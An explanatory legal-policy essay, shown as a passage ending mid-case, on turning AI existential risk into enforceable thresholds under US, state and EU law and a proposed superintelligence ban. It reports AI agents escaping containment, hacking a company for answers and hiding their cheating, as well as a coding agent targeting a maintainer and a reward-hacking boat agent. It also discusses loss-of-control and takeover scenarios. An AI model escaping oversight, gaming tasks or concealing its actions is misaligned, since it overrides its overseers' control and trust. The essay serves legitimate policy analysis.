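# Can "existential risk" be turned into enforceable legal thresholds for AI models?

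## What would a law need before it could act on existential risk?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The concept comes from philosophy, where it groups threats as different as asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Artificial intelligence (AI) joined the list because some researchers think a sufficiently capable system could cause such an outcome through misuse, by accident, or by pursuing goals its developers never intended. Several legislatures now regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of their laws needs a threshold, which is a stated value or condition that changes a developer's duties or an authority's powers once a model meets it. Whether existential risk could be that condition depends on what the concept covers and what a threshold consists of.

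### What the concept covers

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential. Extinction is one of its four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it in good form and then ruins its prospects. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential risks more simply into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

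Under these definitions, the loss of humanity's future matters more than the number of people who die. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would eliminate everything that might have come after. He believed most people would disagree. The death toll, the most natural legal measure of a disaster, would be almost the same for both wars.

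Disempowerment is even harder for a court to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe it as a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic means of regaining it. It could happen while people stay alive and even prosperous, and it could happen slowly, as institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody can take them back. Delegation is not disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights and can replace the systems, but legislators may be unable to tell reversible from irreversible delegation for years.

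Ord concludes that humanity has to manage existential risks by foresight rather than trial and error, because they allow no second chance. Much of the law works by trial and error. For example, a product injures someone, a court awards damages, and manufacturers change the design. No court would remain after human extinction. One might remain if humanity were permanently disempowered, but its orders might not bind whoever held power. A law about existential risk therefore has to act on a prediction, before the harm occurs.

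### A definition without a trigger

US federal law has defined existential risk since December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of that year's defence authorisation act. Under the U.S. Code, it means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A separate term, global catastrophic risk, covers events serious enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Permanent disempowerment without extinction is therefore not an existential risk under the Act, though it might well count as a global catastrophic risk. The definition is also weak because it has no time limit and is not restricted to premature extinction. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so a usable definition has to concern premature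 extinction.

The omission matters little because the Act assigns duties only to government. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. Congress required such figures for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", and it told the Secretary to explain what limits the assessment. The Act also requires a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it. A closing section of this part of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

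Pielke (2024) reported in *Global Existential Risks* that the department published its first assessment in late October 2024, about ten months after the statutory deadline. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote it at the research institute RAND, and it covered six subjects, including AI. Even if the next edition, due in 2033, put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at one in ten, no developer would have to file a form, pause a training run or answer a letter. Congress defined the risk and ordered officials to study it, but did not specify any finding about an AI model that would change anyone's obligations.

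### The six parts of a threshold

A speed limit is the kind of enforceable threshold the Act lacks. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses the example of the American limit of 65 miles per hour, under which whether a driver has broken the law depends only on whether they exceeded 65. Such a limit depends on six decisions: what to measure (speed), what value to set (65), how to measure it (usually with a calibrated radar or laser device), who first decides whether a driver exceeded it (a police officer), what legal consequence follows (typically a fine), and how the driver can appeal (to a court that will hear evidence of a faulty device or a mistaken officer).

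Now take the sentence "this model poses an existential risk" and try to supply the same parts.

The thing to measure is already hard to pin down, since the danger does not sit in the model alone. Sienicki and Sienicki count autonomy, access to outside systems and weak safeguards among the conditions, alongside capability, and they stress that the mix differs from one pathway to the next. They express one common concern as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

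gap(t) = capability(t) − control(t)

Capability here means what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. Control means the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. A statute can't cap the gap between the two as the formula stands, because neither quantity has an agreed scale and one can't be subtracted from the other without a common unit. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the gap as conceptual shorthand and deny that it supplies a universal safety threshold. The gap may widen and still leave an adequate margin, or hold steady at a level that is already unsafe.

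A value is easier to set. If the law measures a probability, a legislature can vote for a limit of one in a thousand or one in a million, but finding out whether a given model exceeds that limit is harder. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among people who have examined the question, but that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. They also combine every source of risk, so they don't show how much a particular model contributes. For speculative new technologies, he thinks no rigorous statistical or scientific method yields precise probabilities. Betting markets can't supply them either. A footnote in his earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, points out that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect.

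Very small probabilities bring a further difficulty. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the chance that its model causes an existential catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the analysis has one chance in a thousand of containing a fatal flaw, and that if it does, the true chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then roughly

(0.001 × 0.001) + (0.999 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.000001

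or one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the developer's report. These numbers are only an illustration, but the structure is Bostrom's: for rare disasters, most of the risk can lie in the chance that the reassuring calculation is wrong. An official who reviews such a report has to judge the quality of the science behind it, and no instrument does that.

None of this makes the risk negligible. Bostrom compares it to a cave that might hold a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to enter. His argument is a reason to doubt laws that wait for a measured probability, but it does not weaken the case for regulation.

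A legislature can create the remaining parts by writing them into law. It can name an agency to decide, attach a consequence such as a ban on release, and let the developer appeal in court. But the appeal would be weak. A driver contesting a speeding ticket can bring an expert on radar, but a developer contesting a finding of existential risk has no accepted measurement to challenge, and the judge has none to uphold. The court could check that the agency followed its procedure and gave reasons, but probably could do no more. The law would still lack a thing to measure and a method for measuring it, which undermines both the threshold value and the appeal.

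### Rules and standards

A legislature does not have to settle everything in advance. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as "drive safely" or "take reasonable care". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that lawmakers decide a rule's content before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides its content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the adjudicator judging what they did. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans.

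A standard for existential risk might forbid developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Kaplow's analysis of costs gives some support for using a standard instead of a detailed rule. One speed limit guides millions of drivers, but few companies train frontier models, so the expense of drafting a detailed rule would be spent on guiding only a handful of parties. A court could also apply the standard to a developer's precautions before anything has gone wrong, much as an inspector can penalise a factory for blocked fire exits. This weakens the objection that a court might decide what the standard requires only after a catastrophe. The harder problem is that a judge deciding what was unreasonable in a road accident can draw on thousands of earlier accidents, while there are no earlier existential catastrophes to draw on.

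American legislators have an extra reason to define their terms carefully, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024). *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft and apply AI laws, cites the ruling and warns that a badly scoped definition carries through into enforcement. Congress can still expressly delegate a definition to an agency, so the handbook overstates the ruling when it concludes that lawmakers can no longer do this. But if a statute referred to existential risk without defining it or delegating the definition, judges rather than specialists would have the last word on its meaning.

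### Proxies, and how they drift

When legislatures can't measure a risk directly, they have mostly used a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the rule is really about. AI laws have used deaths, dollars and amounts of computation, much as speed limits use speed as a proxy for dangerous driving. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how proxies fail, using a distinction from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is overinclusive when it catches harmless cases, such as a careful driver at 70 on an empty road, and underinclusive when it misses dangerous ones, such as a driver doing 50 in fog. Schauer defends the speed limit by arguing that a rule people can easily follow and police can easily enforce is often worth both errors.

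The word "misspecification" comes from AI research. OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learnt to circle through the same bonuses, crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. Laws go wrong in the same way. Nevada's 2011 statute on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred its parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then built a missile system that complied with the treaty's wording by leaving its orbital path before completing a full circuit.

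A proxy that works at first can also fail as technology changes. In 1991 US export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary machines caught up, the Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked, but the government kept this measure until 2006.

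*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly, though it concedes that there is little evidence on purpose clauses and that agencies often treat reviews as box-ticking. It also recommends avoiding proxies where possible, as the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, does by declaring combinations in restraint of trade illegal. Courts also enforce human dignity without a unit to measure it. Officials could see that the supercomputer controls had failed because the machines were on sale. A proxy for existential risk could stop tracking the risk for years without any visible sign, and lawmakers would have to detect the failure through argument or from smaller accidents.

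### Where in a model's life a threshold could apply

To train a frontier model, a developer gathers text, code, images and other data, then uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and operate software. Staff, and sometimes outside experts, test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The company may use the model internally before selling access to the public. Some developers publish the weights, after which nobody can recall every copy.

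A threshold that applies earlier lets a regulator prevent more harm, but with less evidence about the model. Before training, the regulator can learn how much computation the developer plans to use, but can only guess at what the model will be able to do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties based on training computation. They applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Tests after training provide evidence of a model's actual abilities, but by then the company may be using the model or a thief may have copied it. A threshold at release can still keep a model from the public. After a later trigger, such as a reported accident, the regulator can only limit the damage.

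At every stage, the regulator also has to know that the model exists. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that most work on AI governance concerns the substance of rules, and that law must also build the infrastructure to generate and implement them. One of her examples is a registration regime for frontier models. A regulator could use the register to find out whom to ask about a model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

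## What harms do AI laws name in place of existential risk?

A register can identify the companies that train frontier models, but legislators still have to specify which dangers those companies must look for. California, New York and Illinois use thresholds for casualties and monetary damage, and a leading bill in Congress would do the same. The European Union (EU) uses a broad definition with no numbers. None of these definitions mentions extinction or permanent disempowerment, so whether they cover either depends on their exact wording.

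### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss "arising from a single incident" (definition reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack).

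The incident must also follow one of three pathways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

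The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property loss.

New York and Illinois copied almost all of California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's figures, pathways and exclusions. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial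 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the enacted definitions closely track those of the other two states.

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925. It keeps the figures, the three pathways and the exclusions, but its weapons pathway adds cyber weapons and depends on whether the model's help was publicly available instead of whether it reached expert level. Under the bill, a loss of control or a theft of model weights would count as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody was hurt, while the state laws count either one only if it leads to death or bodily injury.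 The bill's emergency orders, which concern "imminent" catastrophic risk, depend on the same definition of harm.

### The EU's broader term

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products and services built on the models. The definition doesn't mention human extinction, though extinction would presumably count as a significant impact on the EU market.

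A voluntary Code of Practice makes the term "systemic risk" more concrete. Independent experts led the drafting for the Commission, and developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The part on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of control, which the Code describes as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

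Loss of control is the closest any of these laws comes to naming existential risk. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that it also appears in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. But under the American definitions, a model that evades control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could cause the specified casualties or damage. The Code has no such minimum. It also lists irreversibility among the signs that a risk is systemic, and expressly includes changes that are "permanently irreversible". Under the American definitions, it doesn't matter whether the harm can be undone.

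On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

### Does the EU definition only postpone the decision?

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the AI Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it. Regulators already used the term "systemic risk" in finance, where it means that the failure of one part brings down the whole system, as happened in 2008. The harms the AI Act covers are more speculative, and many depend on how society uses the models. The test for high-impact capabilities does little to narrow them down, because it compares each model with the best ones so far without specifying the harm to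 prevent. In Carey's view, legislators have put off deciding which dangers matter while appearing to have decided.

Carey argues that the Act passes much of that decision to the companies that create the risk. They take part in drafting the Code, and they test their own models. Carey expects this to favour risks that engineers can quantify. In the drafts the article discusses, threats to fundamental rights had moved from the main list of risks to a secondary one.

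One of Carey's own examples supports the opposing case for open wording. EU fisheries law once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned the policy, since catching the largest fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. If legislators write today's theory of a danger into law in detail, the law may keep enforcing it after scientists abandon it. Researchers understand the dangers of frontier models much less well than those of overfishing, which is a reason to leave the wording of AI laws open.

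Signatories to the Code agree to interpret it according to its purpose so that it remains "future-proof", and to take precautions where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. Its drafters also asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, praises the EU for defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed figure. The American harm figures are harder to change. California's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not change its figures for casualties and damage.

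Carey wrote before the Code was final, and the final text resolves part of the criticism, because signatories can no longer claim to be unsure whether loss of control is a systemic risk. The criticism about delegation still holds, because each signatory writes its own criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. The American laws have the same weakness, even though they define the harm in numbers. In New York, for example, the legislature fixed how severe the harm must be, but a large developer defines the thresholds it will use to judge whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk", and so decides what evidence would show that the model might cause that harm.

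### "Foreseeable" and "material"

Developers that have already warned of an outcome have a weak defence if they argue that nobody can foresee it because it has never happened. *SB 53*, a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the heads of major AI companies signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also notes that developers have repeatedly warned of catastrophic risk.

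However, a general warning does not show that a particular model is dangerous. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British Parliament's upper chamber, reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. A developer could honestly say that it foresaw danger from some later model but not from the one it was about to release.

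The word "material" creates a different problem, because SB 53's definitions do not explain how likely a risk must be to qualify. Suppose one model has a one-in-ten chance of contributing to an accident that seriously injures 60 people. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to the death of all eight billion people alive. The expected numbers of casualties are:

first model: 0.1 × 60 = 6

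second model: 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

If "material" refers only to likelihood, a court would probably find only the first risk material. If it refers to likelihood and severity together, the second risk is much more serious. US courts take the combined approach in securities law, weighing an event's probability against its magnitude to decide whether investors should have been told about it. A court could read SB 53 the same way, but the definition doesn't require it to. The FRONTIER Act mentions both probability and magnitude, but only in its separate test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

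### "Single incident"

The words "single incident" are the main obstacle to applying SB 53 to a slow loss of human control. In July 2025, a broader draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, the bill no longer included "scheme" or "course of conduct".

Gradual disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe it, involves no obvious incident. If it took 20 years, nobody could name the day people lost control, and there might be no casualties or property damage to count. A lawyer could perhaps have called part of this a course of conduct, but it is hardly a single incident. If the systems came from a dozen developers, each could also deny that its model materially contributed.

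The single-incident limit in the state laws probably applies to deaths as well as property damage. A lawyer could argue that it covers only property damage, because no comma separates "property" from "arising from a single incident". But the three pathways are part of the same phrase, so on this reading they would not apply to deaths either, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended. The FRONTIER Act adds the comma, which makes the argument even harder to sustain.

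The third pathway also leaves gaps. The House of Lords Library reports that some experts see an existential risk if an AI system "was given or gained control" over weapons or financial systems. The pathway covers a model that gains power by evading its developer's control, but not one that people deliberately give power to. If the federal government lawfully put a weapons system under a model's command, the exclusion for lawful federal activity would seem to apply however many people died as a result.

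The definitions also deal poorly with an obedient model. If a small group used one to seize power permanently, without any of the listed weapons, neither of the other pathways would fit, because the group would be supervising the model and the model would be doing what its user wanted. Yet the result could be the kind of inescapable dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. The EU's Code handles this case better because it includes concentration of power among the examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks.

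The EU approach is also better suited to slow change. The definition of systemic risk does not require an incident, and the Code treats speed as a contributing feature rather than an essential one. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If people became dependent on AI mainly through cheap, ordinary models, a developer could argue that the risk did not meet this requirement.

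### How similar criteria handled ten real incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how rules of this kind work on real events in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They devised eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, drawing partly on AI laws, including SB 53 and the AI Act, and partly on rules in fields such as public health and finance. They then worked out what the criteria would have recommended in ten documented incidents.

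Five incidents qualified for escalation: a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, two incidents involving Russian disinformation, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, and psychological harm among chatbot users. Two more led only to an alert, which means sharing information or offering support. One was an exposed database at a platform for AI agents. The other was the only loss-of-control case in the sample, in which an autonomous coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The criteria call for immediate escalation when a developer loses control of a model, but this incident did not meet that condition.

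The criteria discarded the remaining three:

- an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part
- military targeting systems, which fell outside the scope of the rules
- an allegation that OpenAI had failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting

The phrase "single incident" matters most for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, because no single image or conversation was severe enough to qualify. At its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. OpenAI reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases qualified only because one of the criteria groups events that share a root cause, an idea taken from EU rules on technology failures at financial firms. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53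 has no provision for grouping events this way.

The study covers only ten incidents and tests its own criteria, not SB 53. None of the incidents came close to threatening humanity, and classifying them required judgement. According to the paper, neither of the two cumulative cases reached the required severity in any single category of harm, which seems inconsistent with the decision to escalate them. The point about SB 53 is better supported because it rests on the statute's wording, not on the ten cases.

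The paper makes suggestions for both sudden and slow harms. For sudden harms, it recommends triggers that do not require an injury. International health rules already work this way, since a country must report even one case of smallpox. SB 53 has one comparable trigger, which applies when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to the health rules by dropping the injury requirement for loss of control and stolen weights.

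For slow harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some losses and raises an alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could likewise respond to an abnormal rise in a harm that never stops completely. The paper cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The analysis concerns individual users, not humanity's control over its future. It does suggest that researchers can track at least some gradual losses of human control as a rate, although companies would first have to agree on what to count.

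### Why 50, when the fear is of billions?

The concept of existential risk does not imply a threshold of 50 casualties. The July draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100, and the September version lowered it to more than 50. This broadened the definition while legislators were narrowing the rest of the bill to satisfy its opponents. The committee's September list of those concessions does not mention the new figure.

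There is still a good argument for a low floor. Any sudden event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, so a developer that looks properly for the smaller disaster should find the larger one too. The developer and the regulator can agree that a model needs safeguards against helping to create a pathogen without settling whether the epidemic would kill thousands or billions. Courts can draw on experience of disasters that kill 50 people, and legislators who think fears of extinction are far-fetched can still vote for the law.

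This argument works only for events that fit the rest of the definition. Even if the legislature reduced the figure from 50 to one, gradual disempowerment and a permanent seizure of power using an obedient model would remain outside the definition, because it also requires a single incident and one of the three pathways.

Even when the definition covers an existential danger, the law has no special rules for it. A model that might steal $1.1 billion and a model that might help to kill everyone both pose a catastrophic risk, and their developers have the same duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and report critical safety incidents. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million in California, while New York's law allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither sum could do much to deter a company that expected a dangerous model to earn it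 billions.

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover mitigation, and the developer breaks the law if it ignores that framework. But the company decides what to promise, and it need not promise more for extinction than for theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, slightly overstates this problem when it objects that the law does not require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk even after finding one. SB 53 lets developers set thresholds in several tiers, so a cautious company could keep its strictest measures for irreversible harm, while another could put most of its effort into harms just above the law's floor, which are more likely and easier to test for.

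A legislature could keep the low harm threshold and add a higher tier, with stricter duties for outcomes from which humanity could not recover. It would then have to define that tier in terms a court could apply. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a direct attempt to do this, targeting AI that could disempower humanity.

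## Can a law ban AI by its power to disempower humanity?

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. It would permanently prohibit any AI system that meets either of two tests. The cognitive test is based on how the system's abilities compare with those of humans. A system meets the disempowerment test if it could destroy humanity or take away humanity's control. The disempowerment test is closer to existential risk than anything in the state laws or the EU's AI Act.

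### What the bill would prohibit

The sponsors changed both tests within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI also qualified if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which included overthrowing or undermining the US government.

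When Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, its cognitive test required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The disempowerment test now also covered destroying humanity and no longer mentioned merely undermining the government. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, still described this test as an ability to "plan and execute" such an outcome, in a report the Los Angeles Times published as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

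The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. The list includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

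Certain company decision-makers, and individuals with no company affiliation, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly break certain provisions, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies would face forced dissolution and the loss of their charters, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. These penalties are far harsher than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

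Neither version of the bill has left committee. Sanders's S. 5493 is in the Senate commerce committee and Casar's H.R. 10538 is in the House oversight committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress would be friendlier to the bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after November's elections. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to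 Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Do released models already exceed human performance?

Under the early September wording, the answer is probably yes. A frontier model on sale in late 2026 can write software, solve advanced mathematical problems, translate between dozens of languages and answer medical and legal questions, all at least as well as most people. It's hard to argue that those fields aren't a "broad range", and the model would only have to match human performance.

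Under the sponsors' first definition of superintelligence, the ban would have covered AI short of superintelligence. Roll Call explains that the term usually means AI beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. But the sponsors' definition was almost the same as the definition of AGI in S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill on military planning. That bill defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

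The later wording, which requires a system to exceed humans in most domains, is stricter, but the result depends on which humans are the comparison and how a regulator divides up the domains. Suppose a regulator lists 20 domains, and a model beats the average adult in 16 of them, a typical professional in 9, and the best living expert in 3. The shares are:

average adult: 16 ÷ 20 = 80%

typical professional: 9 ÷ 20 = 45%

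best expert: 3 ÷ 20 = 15%

The ban would apply only if "human" meant the average adult. Suppose mathematics is one of the nine domains in which the model beats professionals, and the regulator splits it into five branches. If the model beats professionals in all five, it now beats them in 13 of 24 domains, or 54%, and becomes illegal by the professional standard without having changed. These figures are invented, but any court applying the test would have to choose what "human" means and how to divide the domains.

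Congress could make the test usable by naming the comparison group and listing the domains in advance, but the test would still be a proxy for the power to disempower humanity. A system could beat professionals at most intellectual work and have no means of acting on the world. Another could be mediocre at most things but superb at designing viruses. The bill's sponsors address the second kind of system with a ban on precursors.

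### How could anyone prove a power to disempower humanity?

The disempowerment test fills some of the gaps in the American definitions of catastrophic risk. It does not require a minimum number of casualties or a single incident. It also covers an obedient model that a small group could use to seize power, because it concerns what the system can do, whoever directs it. But it fits gradual disempowerment badly, because no single system would have planned it or carried it out.

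Prosecutors would find the planning half of the test easier to prove than the execution half. They could ask a model for a plan and have experts judge it. Nobody can safely let the model try out the full plan, so prosecutors would have to rely on evidence that it can complete smaller tasks.

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. This is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate, conceal their actions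 and break into a company, but disempowering humanity would also require them to defeat governments and armed forces and keep control afterwards.

Testing each necessary ability separately wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and a model succeeds at each one in 80% of tests. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

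or about one in three. But they may not be independent. If the model always fails at all five steps together, the overall chance is 80%. If a different step fails each time, it is zero. The tests can't distinguish these cases, and a real opponent would respond to the early steps in ways that no test reproduces. Even if everybody agreed on the figure, the jury would still need to know what chance of success makes a model's capabilities "sufficient".

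A charge of attempt might be easier to prove. According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties also apply to anyone who attempts to violate the ban, and federal courts generally require only an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Some companies have announced superintelligence as their goal, and Meta named a division after it in 2025. A company could reply that it intends to build something safe, but the disempowerment test has no exception for a dangerous capability that its owner intends to control.

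### Would the ban be too vague to enforce?

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from punishing people under a law so vague that it gives no fair notice of what it forbids, or so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a law about risk in *Johnson v. United States* (2015).

Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm after a felony conviction. The maximum sentence was normally ten years, but the Armed Career Criminal Act imposed a minimum of 15 on anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. It counted as violent felonies burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government argued that the last clause covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled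 shotgun.

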